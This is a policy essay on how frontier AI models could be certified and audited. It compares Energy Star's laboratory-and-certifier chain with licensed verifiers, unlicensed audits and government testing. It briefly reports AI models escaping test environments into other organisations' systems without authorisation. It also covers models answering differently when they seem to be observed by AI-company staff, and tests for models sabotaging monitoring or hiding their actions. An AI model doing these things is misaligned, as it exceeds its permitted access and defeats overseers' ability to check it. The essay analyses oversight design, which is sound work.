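Compliance was lower after the reform. In 2013 a trade association for makers of heating and cooling equipment announced that its members' products had a 2012 compliance rate of 97.2%. *AHRI program exceeds EPA compliance rate* (ACHR News, 2013) reported that this was four percentage points above Energy Star's average, which implies an average of about 93%, close to the 94% in 2023.

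However, the comparison doesn't show that products got worse. The inspector general tested three kinds of electronics but no light bulbs, and bought models available from major retailers without asking anyone to nominate suspicious ones.

The specifications were also easy to meet, so a high compliance rate was not much of an achievement. The inspector general tested 30 products without the label, and 18 of them met the Energy Star standard. Two of the ten unlabelled DVD products used less standby power than 38 of the 40 labelled ones. In some categories, nearly every product on the market qualified before the EPA tightened its rules, including 98% of computers and 99% of mailing machines.

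The EPA Office of Inspector General thought this defeated the purpose of the label, because Congress had told the programme to promote products meeting "the highest energy conservation standards". In September 2010 the EPA replied that promoting such products was not its aim. It said it wanted to influence as many ordinary purchases as possible, and that most people would not pay extra for the most efficient model. In a second reply three weeks later, it adopted Congress's wording as its goal. The first reply was more candid and described a reasonable policy. But compliance rates are not enough to decide which policy is better, because a stricter specification can lead to both more failures and more efficient products.

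In 2009, the inspector general found no sign that self-certification was letting substandard products into the program. A few months later, GAO got 15 fictitious products approved. These findings are compatible because most established manufacturers were reporting honest figures for real products, even though the system could not have stopped a manufacturer from lying.

The reform's clearest achievement was closing this route, since a product now has to exist for a recognised laboratory to test it. The evidence for this comes from the rules themselves. GAO's 2011 follow-up found "considerable progress", but it relied on document reviews and interviews with the programme's partners, which is a weaker test than submitting another batch of fake applications.

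Far more models are also tested now. The EPA tested 160 in its first five years of verification testing, whereas certifiers tested more than seven times as many in 2023 alone. Manufacturers now lose the label for failures that would once have gone unnoticed. It is unknown whether the average labelled product became more efficient as a result. Finding out would require judging random samples of the same product categories from before and after 2011 against the same specification, which the published results do not allow.

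### A change of scheme owner

The greatest recent threat to Energy Star came from the federal government rather than from failed tests. In early 2025, reports emerged that the EPA planned to eliminate the programme, and the Trump administration then proposed no fiscal 2026 funding for the office that runs it. The EPA's head, Lee Zeldin, also talked about privatising it or moving it to the Energy Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *EPA's Popular Energy Star Program Moved to Energy Department* (2026). The EPA's workforce fell from 16,155 at the start of 2025 to 12,448 in July. Utility Dive reported that some of those cuts were in Energy Star, and Contracting Business' *Department of Energy Takes Control of Energy Star Efficiency Program* (2026) linked staff reductions to slower certification of new products.

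Congress kept the programme going by requiring the EPA to spend at least $33 million on it in fiscal 2026. Then, on 3 March 2026, the EPA and the Energy Department signed a *Memorandum of Agreement on the ENERGY STAR Program* that made the Energy Department the lead agency. The agreement runs for ten years but is not binding, and either agency can leave with 365 days' notice. It gave them 90 days to agree on a transition plan, which they finished on 28 August, almost three months late.

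Under the plan, the Energy Department will take over the trademark, partnership agreements and databases by July 2027. It must also take on the agreements with Canada, Switzerland and Japan, according to the trade association ASA's *ENERGY STAR Transition Plan Sets Twelve-Month Path from EPA to DOE* (2026). The department still has to recruit staff for the programme. Utility Dive reported in September that electrical manufacturers were preparing to ask Congress for assurances that funds could move between the agencies without interruption.

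Laboratories and certifiers can keep working through all this, but they cannot write new specifications. According to the Congressional Research Service, the transition plan acknowledges that the EPA has not worked on updating any specifications since early 2025. In 2010 the agency planned to revise its specifications for electronics about every two years, so the pause has already lasted nearly a full cycle. Refrigerator standards can remain useful through a delay that long, but a test of what frontier AI models can do might be useless by the end of it.

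## The case for licensing and accrediting private AI evaluators

In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US government's adviser on telecommunications policy, proposed certification as a way to build a market for trustworthy AI, with Energy Star as its first example. NTIA's *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024) describes the label as information that buyers recognise and trust, and credits its wide adoption with substantial energy savings. NTIA hoped that similar schemes would give AI buyers information they lacked. It also suggested that lawmakers could encourage companies to take part by protecting certified ones from some legal claims.

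NTIA praised the Energy Star label's effect on the market but did not discuss the laboratories, certifiers and accreditation bodies behind it. Yet the label required little verification in 2010, when GAO investigators obtained it for a gas-powered alarm clock that did not exist. NTIA acknowledged that a new certification scheme would struggle to gain credibility, and it agreed with 23 attorneys general that the evaluation process had to be transparent. Later proposals focus much more on who does the checking.

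### Why license evaluators?

The case starts with the developers' conflict of interest. Fathom, an organisation that has spent two years developing a licensing model, argues that industry "can't be expected or trusted to grade its own homework", even if it means well. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* notes that Anthropic, itself a developer, has also concluded that "self-assessment is not enough". A developer that tests its own model chooses the test, the harness (the tools and computing budget around the model) and when to stop looking. Even an honest developer can stop too soon, because a bad result delays a release. Brundage and colleagues add that publishing more information would not solve the problem, because many of the relevant details are legitimately secret and experts have to interpret them. Someone therefore has to examine them on the public's behalf.

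Advocates of licensing would rather not leave AI evaluation to government alone. Fathom thinks government cannot keep up with the speed and complexity of AI. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes licensing verifiers because Congress would not have to write detailed technical standards into law. Energy Star offers some support for this view, since the EPA runs a large programme with a small staff by leaving the testing to others. But the agency still needs the expertise to write the specifications.

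Buyers and regulators also need a way to tell a rigorous evaluator from a lenient one. Suppose one evaluator spends 400 hours attacking a model's safeguards and another spends 20, and both report that they found no general way through. A customer who reads the two announcements cannot tell which evaluation was more thorough, but the developer knows, and the 20-hour evaluator is cheaper and less likely to find problems. If developers choose their evaluators freely, an evaluator may lose business by being rigorous. A licence would set a minimum standard, and a published scope of accreditation would list the tests an evaluator is competent to run.

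This last argument is the most important one for licensing. The conflict of interest is a reason to have some form of outside evaluation, and the limits of government are a reason to use private evaluators, but neither is a reason to license them. Licensing is worth the trouble only if evaluators differ in quality in ways that their customers cannot see or do not want to see.

### Fathom's model and its first adopters

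Fathom proposes that government license private bodies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to check AI systems. Government would define the safety outcomes and leave the methods to the IVOs. For example, government might require that a model give no meaningful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and each IVO would decide which questions to ask the model and how to score its answers. Several IVOs would compete, and companies whose systems passed would gain a trusted signal of safety and more legal certainty.

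Fathom wants IVOs to test models with their own tools, which it compares to crash-testing a car instead of checking the manufacturer's paperwork. Verification would be compulsory for catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control over AI, and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. Fathom acknowledges that a competitive market suits the voluntary part better than the compulsory part. This is a large concession, because competition is supposed to keep the methods up to date. Companies that volunteer want a certificate that impresses customers, but those required to have one may just want whichever is easiest to get.

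Two states have taken up the idea, according to Fathom. In April 2026, Virginia ordered a formal study of the IVO framework. In May, Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in which the state sets safety outcomes and independent experts verify whether products achieve them. The pilot could show whether verifiers can turn a state's outcomes into workable tests. It will provide less evidence about reluctant developers, since they can stay out.

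Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework in June 2026. As Fathom summarises it, the framework calls for CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, to set safety outcomes and for qualified independent evaluators to do the assessments. Standards, licensing and pooled funding would help increase the supply of evaluators, and other rules would stop developers from seeking out lenient ones. Government could also block or deter a model's deployment if a third party found its risk unacceptable. An evaluator's finding would then have far more force than a failed Energy Star test, after which a manufacturer loses the label but can usually keep selling the product.

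### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft that would have put IVOs into federal law. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Trahan's office, names CAISI as the licensing authority. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire a licensed IVO to audit whether they followed their own published frameworks for managing catastrophic risk and to judge whether those frameworks were good enough. CAISI could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence, used obsolete methods or broke the rules.

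The sponsors reworked the draft over seven weeks of feedback, according to Capitol Releases. On 23 July they introduced the result as a separate bill, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would move licensing from CAISI to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It would also split the IVO's two jobs. Every "large" developer would hire an auditor, who would not need a licence, to check each year whether it was following its framework. Only "very large" developers would need an IVO to judge whether the framework and safeguards were adequate. A developer would count as very large if, over the previous three years, it had taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

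An applicant for a licence would submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods, its procedure for prescribing corrective action, its subcontractors and the qualifications of its staff. It would also have to explain how the methods would keep pace with the technology. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of the plan was adequate. Expert panels on particular catastrophic risks could advise on these decisions.

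**Conflicts of interest.** The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules on IVOs' independence. The rules would require IVOs to report their sources of funding and revenue, and to examine their staff and leaders for ties to the industry. The bill itself bars unlicensed auditors and the developers they audit from having a financial interest in each other, and bars any payment that depends on the audit's results. For IVOs, it leaves such prohibitions to the Under Secretary.

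**Access and reporting.** Developers would have to give an IVO prompt access to the unredacted records, staff and systems it reasonably needed. They could impose security rules, but the IVO would have to disclose in its report any material limits on its access. At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether the fixes were adequate. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use.

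The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if the IVO's plan was misleading, the IVO seriously departed from the plan, or its methods became obsolete. More unusually, an IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to have acceptable safeguards. It could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

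That last rule gives verifiers a reason to care about the real result as well as the procedure. It also encourages them to recommend every remedy they can think of, because a warning on file could save their licence later. The rule can only work if somebody discovers the failure, and catastrophes are so rare that a lenient IVO might operate for years before one exposed it. The bill would also protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, with an exception for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Few organisations might take on the work without this protection, but it makes the threat of losing the licence the main check on their conduct.

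The FRONTIER Act may require less testing than Fathom's crash-test comparison suggests. The bill defines an assessment as a review of the adequacy of a developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and mitigation. An IVO would have the access to test a model, and the Under Secretary could make testing a minimum requirement, but the July text does not expressly require an IVO to run its own tests. An IVO could plausibly meet the definition by reviewing the developer's test results.

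The standard for passing is also unlike any in Energy Star. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a balance that no laboratory can measure the way it measures kilowatt-hours. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

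AVERI, the institute where Brundage works, called the bipartisan July bill "the strongest federal proposal to date" but wanted its auditing provisions clarified, according to Capitol Releases. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has since revised it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* on 4 December that the new version still relies on IVOs, leaves stronger state laws in place and contains no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it, but the two are still talking. Senator Adam Schiff's new MONITOR Act also relies on IVOs, and would require government approval before any advanced model is released. None of these bills has become law.

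### Assurance levels as tiers of accreditation

A single licence would treat a three-week test and a year-long investigation as the same kind of work. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Their cost figures are loose estimates, and their dates are when they thought each level might become possible.

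| Level | Typical length and cost | What the auditor relies on | What it could still miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Remote access to several versions of a model, plus some private information | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | Possible in January 2026 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Internal documents, samples of logs, staff interviews, repeats of the developer's own tests | Problems in systems outside the sample; hidden training runs | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
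| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models and continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Multiple audit teams, inspections of facilities, checks on hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Perhaps late 2027 |

An AAL-1 auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it. It might report that it found no evidence in three weeks of testing that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor might report that it repeated the company's tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

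The higher levels exist because an accurate audit of one system can still give a misleading picture of the company. A developer may have a well-protected public model and a riskier internal one. It may also switch on a new tool or loosen a filter the week after the audit, which changes the risk without changing the underlying model.

The accreditation programme that Brundage and colleagues called for would have tiers and specialist endorsements, and the four AALs could serve as the tiers. Because AALs describe audits rather than organisations, an accreditation body would have to assess whether an evaluator was fit to carry out audits at a given level. For AAL-1, its assessors would mainly watch the evaluator run tests and check its disclosures of interest. For AAL-2, they would also check that it could protect confidential documents, had enough clients to survive losing one, and imposed a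 waiting period on staff who moved to or from a developer. For AAL-3, the evaluator would need a team that could monitor a company for years and was paid by someone other than that company.

An evaluator's accreditation might then read "AAL-2 for cyber, AAL-1 for loss of control, none for biology". A small specialist could enter the market at the lowest tier, and a developer could not pass off a few weeks of remote testing as a full investigation. An accreditation body should not offer the top two tiers yet, because assessors judge competence by watching people do the work, and nobody has shown how to do an AAL-4 audit.

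### Building the chain

Each of Energy Star's four roles could have a counterpart in AI. The July bill fills them quite differently.

| Role | Energy Star | AI chain on the same pattern | July 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme owner | EPA | A Commerce Department office that writes the test methods and pass marks | Under Secretary sets minimum requirements; each IVO proposes its own methods |
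| Accreditation body | A2LA and others | A body that examines AI laboratories and certifiers | None; the Under Secretary licenses IVOs directly |
| Certification body | More than 20 private certifiers | A private body that reviews test reports and decides | IVO |
| Test laboratory | More than 500 recognised laboratories | Specialists in biological, cyber and loss-of-control tests | IVO or its subcontractors |

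The laboratories need separate scopes because the tests require different people and equipment. A cyber laboratory needs simulated networks and staff who can tell a real break-in from a fault in the set-up. A biological laboratory needs scientists who can judge whether a model's advice would work, and secure ways to handle advice that would. A loss-of-control laboratory needs to build situations in which a model could disable monitoring or conceal its actions, and which are realistic enough that the model does not recognise them as tests. Each scope should list individual methods, as Energy Star's do, because a laboratory that can measure a model's hacking ability with the safeguards off may be poor at attacking those safeguards.

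Suppose a developer called Calder wants to certify a new model, Heron. The specification (its figures are invented) sets a limit for each dangerous capability. If Heron exceeds a limit, its safeguards in that area must withstand 300 hours of expert attack.

1. **Application.** Calder gives the certifier a digital fingerprint of the model and a full description of its filters, instructions and tools. It also lists Heron's smaller and customised versions, so that the certifier can decide which of them the tests will cover.

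2. **Capability tests.** The cyber laboratory runs Heron against a simulated network 20 times with the safeguards off, and it breaks in 12 times. The limit is five. Heron also exceeds the biological limit. The loss-of-control laboratory puts it in 500 situations where it could sabotage its monitoring, and it never does. None of the laboratories says whether Heron passes.

3. **Safeguard tests.** The cyber safeguards hold for 300 hours. The biological laboratory finds a general way around the safeguards after 40.

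4. **Decision.** The certifier confirms that each method was within the laboratory's scope and that all three tested the same version of Heron. It then applies the limits.

The loss-of-control result shows why the certifier needs a rule for uncertainty. No sabotage in 500 trials does not mean that the true rate is zero. If the trials are independent and representative, the highest rate $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the solution to:

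$$(1-p)^{500} = 0.05$$

This gives a rate of about 0.6%. If the specification allows at most 1%, Heron meets it. With only 200 trials, the rate would have been about 1.5%, and Heron would have missed the 1% limit even with no failures.

The certifier refuses the certificate because of the biological safeguards and records the refusal on a list that all certifiers share, so Calder can't quietly take the same version to a more lenient firm. Calder strengthens the filter, and the biological laboratory starts its tests again. The cyber laboratory runs a shorter check that the new filter has not weakened the protections it tested earlier. This time the safeguards hold for 300 hours, and the certifier approves Heron.

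The Commerce Department office adds Heron to a public register. The entry lists the exact version, the certifier, the laboratories, the edition of each test method and the changes that would end the certificate. It also gives the number of hours of attack the safeguards withstood, but leaves out the attacks themselves.

Energy Star's 10% retesting rate for refrigerators would not work here, because 10% of a dozen frontier models is about one. The scheme would have to retest every certified model on a schedule and after important changes. To test the safeguards, a laboratory could open an ordinary customer account without telling Calder, much as Energy Star's certifiers buy refrigerators from shops. It could also compare the public service's responses with a statistical signature of the certified model, a technique that Brundage and colleagues include in AAL-2. Capability tests are harder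 to run unannounced, because only Calder can switch the safeguards off.

Six months later, a laboratory gets past the biological safeguards in 15 hours. Under a system like Energy Star's, the certifier would tell the scheme owner before it told Calder, and the register would soon show that Heron had lost its certificate. Customers might leave or insurers might raise their prices, but a dangerous model could stay in use unless someone had the legal power to restrict it. The July bill would provide that power through emergency orders for imminent catastrophic risks.

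### One body to test and judge

The bills' biggest departure from Energy Star is that one licensed body would both run the tests and judge the results. Under the July text, the same IVO could, in Heron's case, design the biological test, run it, decide that 300 hours was long enough, recommend a stronger filter to Calder and then judge whether its own recommendation had worked. Fathom wants the builder, the tester and the standard-setter to be separate, which keeps the developer from evaluating its own work. But Fathom does not assign anyone to check the tester's work before the result counts.

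Supporters can reasonably defend letting one organisation both test and certify. Energy Star can separate the two roles because a test report contains nearly everything a certifier needs. An AI evaluator often learns what to look for during the test, and may struggle to put all of it into a report for someone else to judge. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and adjust the scope as problems emerge, which is difficult if another organisation has fixed the method in advance. There may also be too few qualified organisations to fill two separate tiers. Even Energy Star does not fully separate the roles when certifiers oversee manufacturers' laboratories.

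Fathom welcomed the FRONTIER Act because it would let competing verifiers improve their methods instead of fixing one in law. But with that freedom, two IVOs with different approved methods could reach different verdicts on the same model, and a developer could hire the one whose method suited it. Energy Star prevents this by forbidding certifiers to interpret the specification. The Under Secretary could limit these differences by setting demanding minimum requirements for every assessment.

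Leaving out the accreditation body also weakens one of advocates' main arguments for private verifiers, that government lacks technical staff. The Under Secretary would still have to decide whether every element of each IVO's plan was adequate, and later whether its methods had become obsolete. These are among the hardest technical judgements in the system. The EPA leaves most of the equivalent work to accreditation bodies.

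The July text of the bill partly addresses the lack of a second opinion by letting the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings, but it does not require a different IVO to carry it out. Adding that requirement would be a small change and would do more for the system's credibility than another disclosure rule. Congress could also keep IVOs as they are for broad judgements about a company, and require separately accredited laboratories to run the few tests that are defined well enough to delegate.

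## The case for outside audits without a licence for auditors

Six leading AI companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. None of those auditors will need a licence, because the United States has no licensing system for them. The argument for going ahead without one is that audits would be useful now, while a licensing system would take a long time to build, might lock outdated methods into law, and could shut out some of the few people able to do the work.

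### Audits now, licences later

The delay could be long. Khan (2026) critiques OpenAI's policy proposals in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Khan expects the test methods and a body of certified assessors to take several years to develop. The FRONTIER Act would allow 180 days just to write rules on verifiers' independence.

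Auditors already have plenty to examine. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents. An auditor could check this winter whether those companies have sealed their test environments, without waiting for agreement on how to measure a model's ability to help make a biological weapon.

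Methods are also changing quickly. Krywko writes in the Scientific American article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard yet exists for what a rigorous audit involves. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while changing who they seemed to be working for. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI company's employee. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. If a licensing rule had required auditors to detect this behaviour by reading the model's reasoning, they would now miss much of it.

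This is a good argument against writing test methods into a licence, but a weaker one against licensing auditors at all. For example, a rule that auditors may not own shares in the developer will not go out of date when the next model arrives. The FRONTIER Act is more exposed to the problem, because an independent verification organization could lose its licence for using obsolete methods, or for seriously departing from its approved plan in order to use better ones.

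The shortage of specialists is harder to solve. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. Very few organisations could supply that. Large firms with compliance departments would probably find it easiest to get a licence, while five biologists who know exactly which questions to ask a model might not have an organisation chart or a file of internal audits. Narrow scopes of accreditation, like those in Energy Star, would help such a group, but it would still have to pay for the assessment and the paperwork.

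### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The accord is voluntary and very short. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

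webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the terms in detail. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. They should also stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
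3. "An independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The third layer is narrower than it may sound. An auditor could truthfully report that a weak filter works as its designers intended without checking whether it would stop a determined attacker. The wording also lets a company choose either an "auditor" or an "evaluator", so an accountancy firm that samples records and a laboratory that attacks the model would both qualify, although their reports would have little in common.

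The accord set no dates, but on 3 December the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, met the administration's AI task force and agreed on deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that by 31 December 2026 each company will form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it plans to introduce the controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls must be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" for a board committee to review compliance by then.

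These deadlines are easier to meet than they look. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A signed contract would therefore be enough for December. The January standards apply to the companies' controls, not to the auditors. The order is also awkward, because the auditors may start work a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against. A company might ask its new auditor to help write the standards, and the auditor would then be judging its own advice.

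### Compulsory audits

The companies acknowledged in the accord that it might make sense to turn its terms into law. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint published on 2 June 2026, had already suggested how. Each large frontier developer would "annually retain an independent third party" to check whether the developer had followed the safety rules, including its own published framework for managing risk. OpenAI wants common standards for these audits so that one audit can serve several jurisdictions, but it does not propose a licence for the auditors.

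The blueprint is only partly a no-licence proposal, however, because developers whose models passed certain capability thresholds would also undergo periodic technical assessments by organisations that CAISI had certified. The assessors would examine matters such as security, powerful models used inside the company, and how far AI was speeding up its own development. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* also called the federal proposals from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, who favour licensing, "a productive step forward".

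The FRONTIER Act divides the work in much the same way, so both camps would let an unlicensed firm check whether a company keeps its promises. They disagree mainly about who may judge whether those promises are good enough.

Anthropic seems to have moved towards the no-licence side. Fathom's summary of its June framework included licensing among the ways to increase the supply of evaluators. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, under which evaluators would need no licence. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered this weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic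 has promised to rewrite that wording. A court would presumably want to know how competent the evaluator behind the government's evidence was, but by then the dispute would already be urgent.

Illinois has gone further than Congress with SB 315, which became law in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. Illinois developers looking for an auditor currently have no federal licence or established accreditation scheme to guide them, so much depends on how strictly the state enforces the independence requirement.

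Those audits might also never happen. OpenAI wants a federal law to build on SB 315 and similar state laws, then override them. Khan warns that if Congress overrides state laws before the federal system works, neither will be in operation for a time. That could happen before the first Illinois audit report is due.

### How developers use outside assessors now

Developers already hire outsiders to assess their models without any licensing system. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how its member companies use these assessments or have considered using them. A developer first tests whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability and, if it has, adds safeguards and tests those. Outsiders can help at either stage, and are most useful when a model is close to a threshold or its safeguards are new. For models well below any threshold, a limited check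 may be enough.

The Forum distinguishes several kinds of work:

| Assessment | What the outsider does | A weakness the Forum acknowledges |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Repeats the developer's tests | Needs a nearly identical model and full details of the original tests |
| Methodology review | Asks whether the tests measure the right thing | Misses mistakes made while running them |
| Holistic review | Follows the reasoning from test results to the decision to release | Relies on documents, which may not match practice |
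| Open-ended assessment | Tests the model using the outsider's own methods | Quality varies between assessors |
| Adversarial testing | Attacks the safeguards | Depends heavily on the testers' skill |

If a developer finds that its model falls just short of the threshold for carrying out AI research by itself, the Forum would consider that result a good candidate for replication, because a small error could change the conclusion. A methodology review is more useful earlier, while the developer can still change the tests. The reviewer might ask whether a hacking exercise measures the ability to attack real systems or only the ability to solve puzzles.

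This variety partly supports the case against a single licence, since someone who can spot a gap in a written safety argument may be bad at breaking through a filter. But in the Forum's account, the developer also controls much of the process. The developer chooses the assessor, the timing and the depth of the work, and the Forum advises giving outsiders only the minimum information necessary. The Forum presents these as current practices rather than standards, and says that outside assessments should complement a company's internal work, not replace it.

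### Who counts as an auditor?

The main objection is that a promise to hire an independent auditor means little if nobody has defined what counts as independent or who counts as an auditor. In *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune article, Desai (2026) argues that the accord does not specify who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped to design its controls, or agree a scope that left out the main risks, and still publish a favourable report. Customers could easily mistake that report for approval of the whole system.

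Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from stricter rules. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) calls for similar caution, since it was also written by an auditor. It argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. But people who don't sell audits have raised similar concerns. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, Wheeler (2026) objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Khan criticises OpenAI's blueprint because the company under audit would hire and pay the auditor, and suggests rotating auditors or having someone else select them.

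The objection is right about the accord, but it doesn't follow that auditors need a licence. Several of Desai's own remedies are forms of disclosure. Auditors would reveal their commercial relationships before starting work, explain their methods, and state what they left out. Desai also wants minimum qualifications and independent checks on quality, but recommends accreditation only "where appropriate".

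Disclosure would address part of the problem that licensing is meant to solve. If the 400-hour and 20-hour evaluators in the earlier example had to publish their hours, customers could tell them apart. A useful report would also list any access the developer refused, the auditor's other income from that developer, and any changes to the scope after work began. It should disclose whether an earlier auditor left before finishing, because otherwise a developer could dismiss a critical auditor and publish only the successor's report.

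Someone still has to check that the disclosures are true. A dishonest auditor could make up the hours it reports, just as GAO's investigators made up a laboratory. Even accurate hours do not show whether the attackers were skilled, which is why an accreditation body watches laboratory staff at work.

Some conflicts of interest would not appear on a form. In September 2026 Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with a right to publish their findings. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that this was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo thinks auditors who have a desk at the company and go to staff drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become their friends. Licensing would not reveal these friendships either, though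 it could limit how long an auditor stays at a company.

The companies could start requiring disclosure without a new law, because they have already agreed under the accord to meet regularly and set standards. This could be enough if a favourable audit only informs customers, who can ignore a report that is vague about its methods. But if the audit also brings legal protection or permission to release a model, even an unconvincing report is valuable to the developer, and government would need to decide who may write one.

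## The case for government testing

A government could test AI models itself instead of deciding which private firms may do so. Few companies build frontier models, so one public body might be able to test every major release. It could use classified information about attackers, and it would not need the developers' fees. American and British officials already test some models before release, although developers take part voluntarily and the rules of the newest American scheme are secret.

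### A handful of developers

In the June 2026 paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan argues that governments need private assessors when there is too much work for officials. Khan's example is FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies and relies on private firms for security assessments. The same reasoning applies to Energy Star, because the EPA could not test 13,000 newly certified products a year. But there are only about five frontier AI developers, so Khan doubts that the United States needs to create a private assessment industry. Government assessors could start sooner, and would be more independent because the companies they tested would not be paying them.

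Government evaluators could also use classified intelligence. An evaluator who knows which step in making a weapon is currently stopping a terrorist group can test whether a model would help with that step. Khan cautions that this advantage is mostly theoretical so far, because CAISI's staff would need clearances and other agencies have no working arrangements for sharing such material with them.

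Khan calls government testing "second-party" assessment. In product testing, a second party is usually a buyer, and the US government buys AI from the companies it would test. *Trump killed his own AI order* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a legal fight between the administration and Anthropic over a Pentagon contract. Public funding would remove the conflict of interest over fees, but not the one that comes from the government being a customer.

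Khan considers a mixture of public and private assessors "reasonable" because the number of model versions and internal deployments could grow.

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, focuses more on making the tests compulsory. Developers would have to submit every frontier model for review before release, and could not release a model that failed. Sexton points out that the United States vets medicines and nuclear technology in advance. The memo also mentions cars, which are a poor example because American carmakers certify their own vehicles.

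Sexton thinks either CAISI or licensed IVOs could do the vetting, though CAISI would have clearer authority and easier access to classified information. Sexton also identifies a gap in both House proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the earlier Great American AI Act. Neither requires anyone to decide before a model's public release whether to block it.

### What governments test now

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs security agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners",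 whom the government helps to choose. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

This is much narrower than what Sexton wants. The benchmark covers hacking, not biological weapons or loss of control, and NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to join, and that the order provides no new money. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues more hopefully that a government benchmark for dangerous abilities is the foundation a compulsory system would need.

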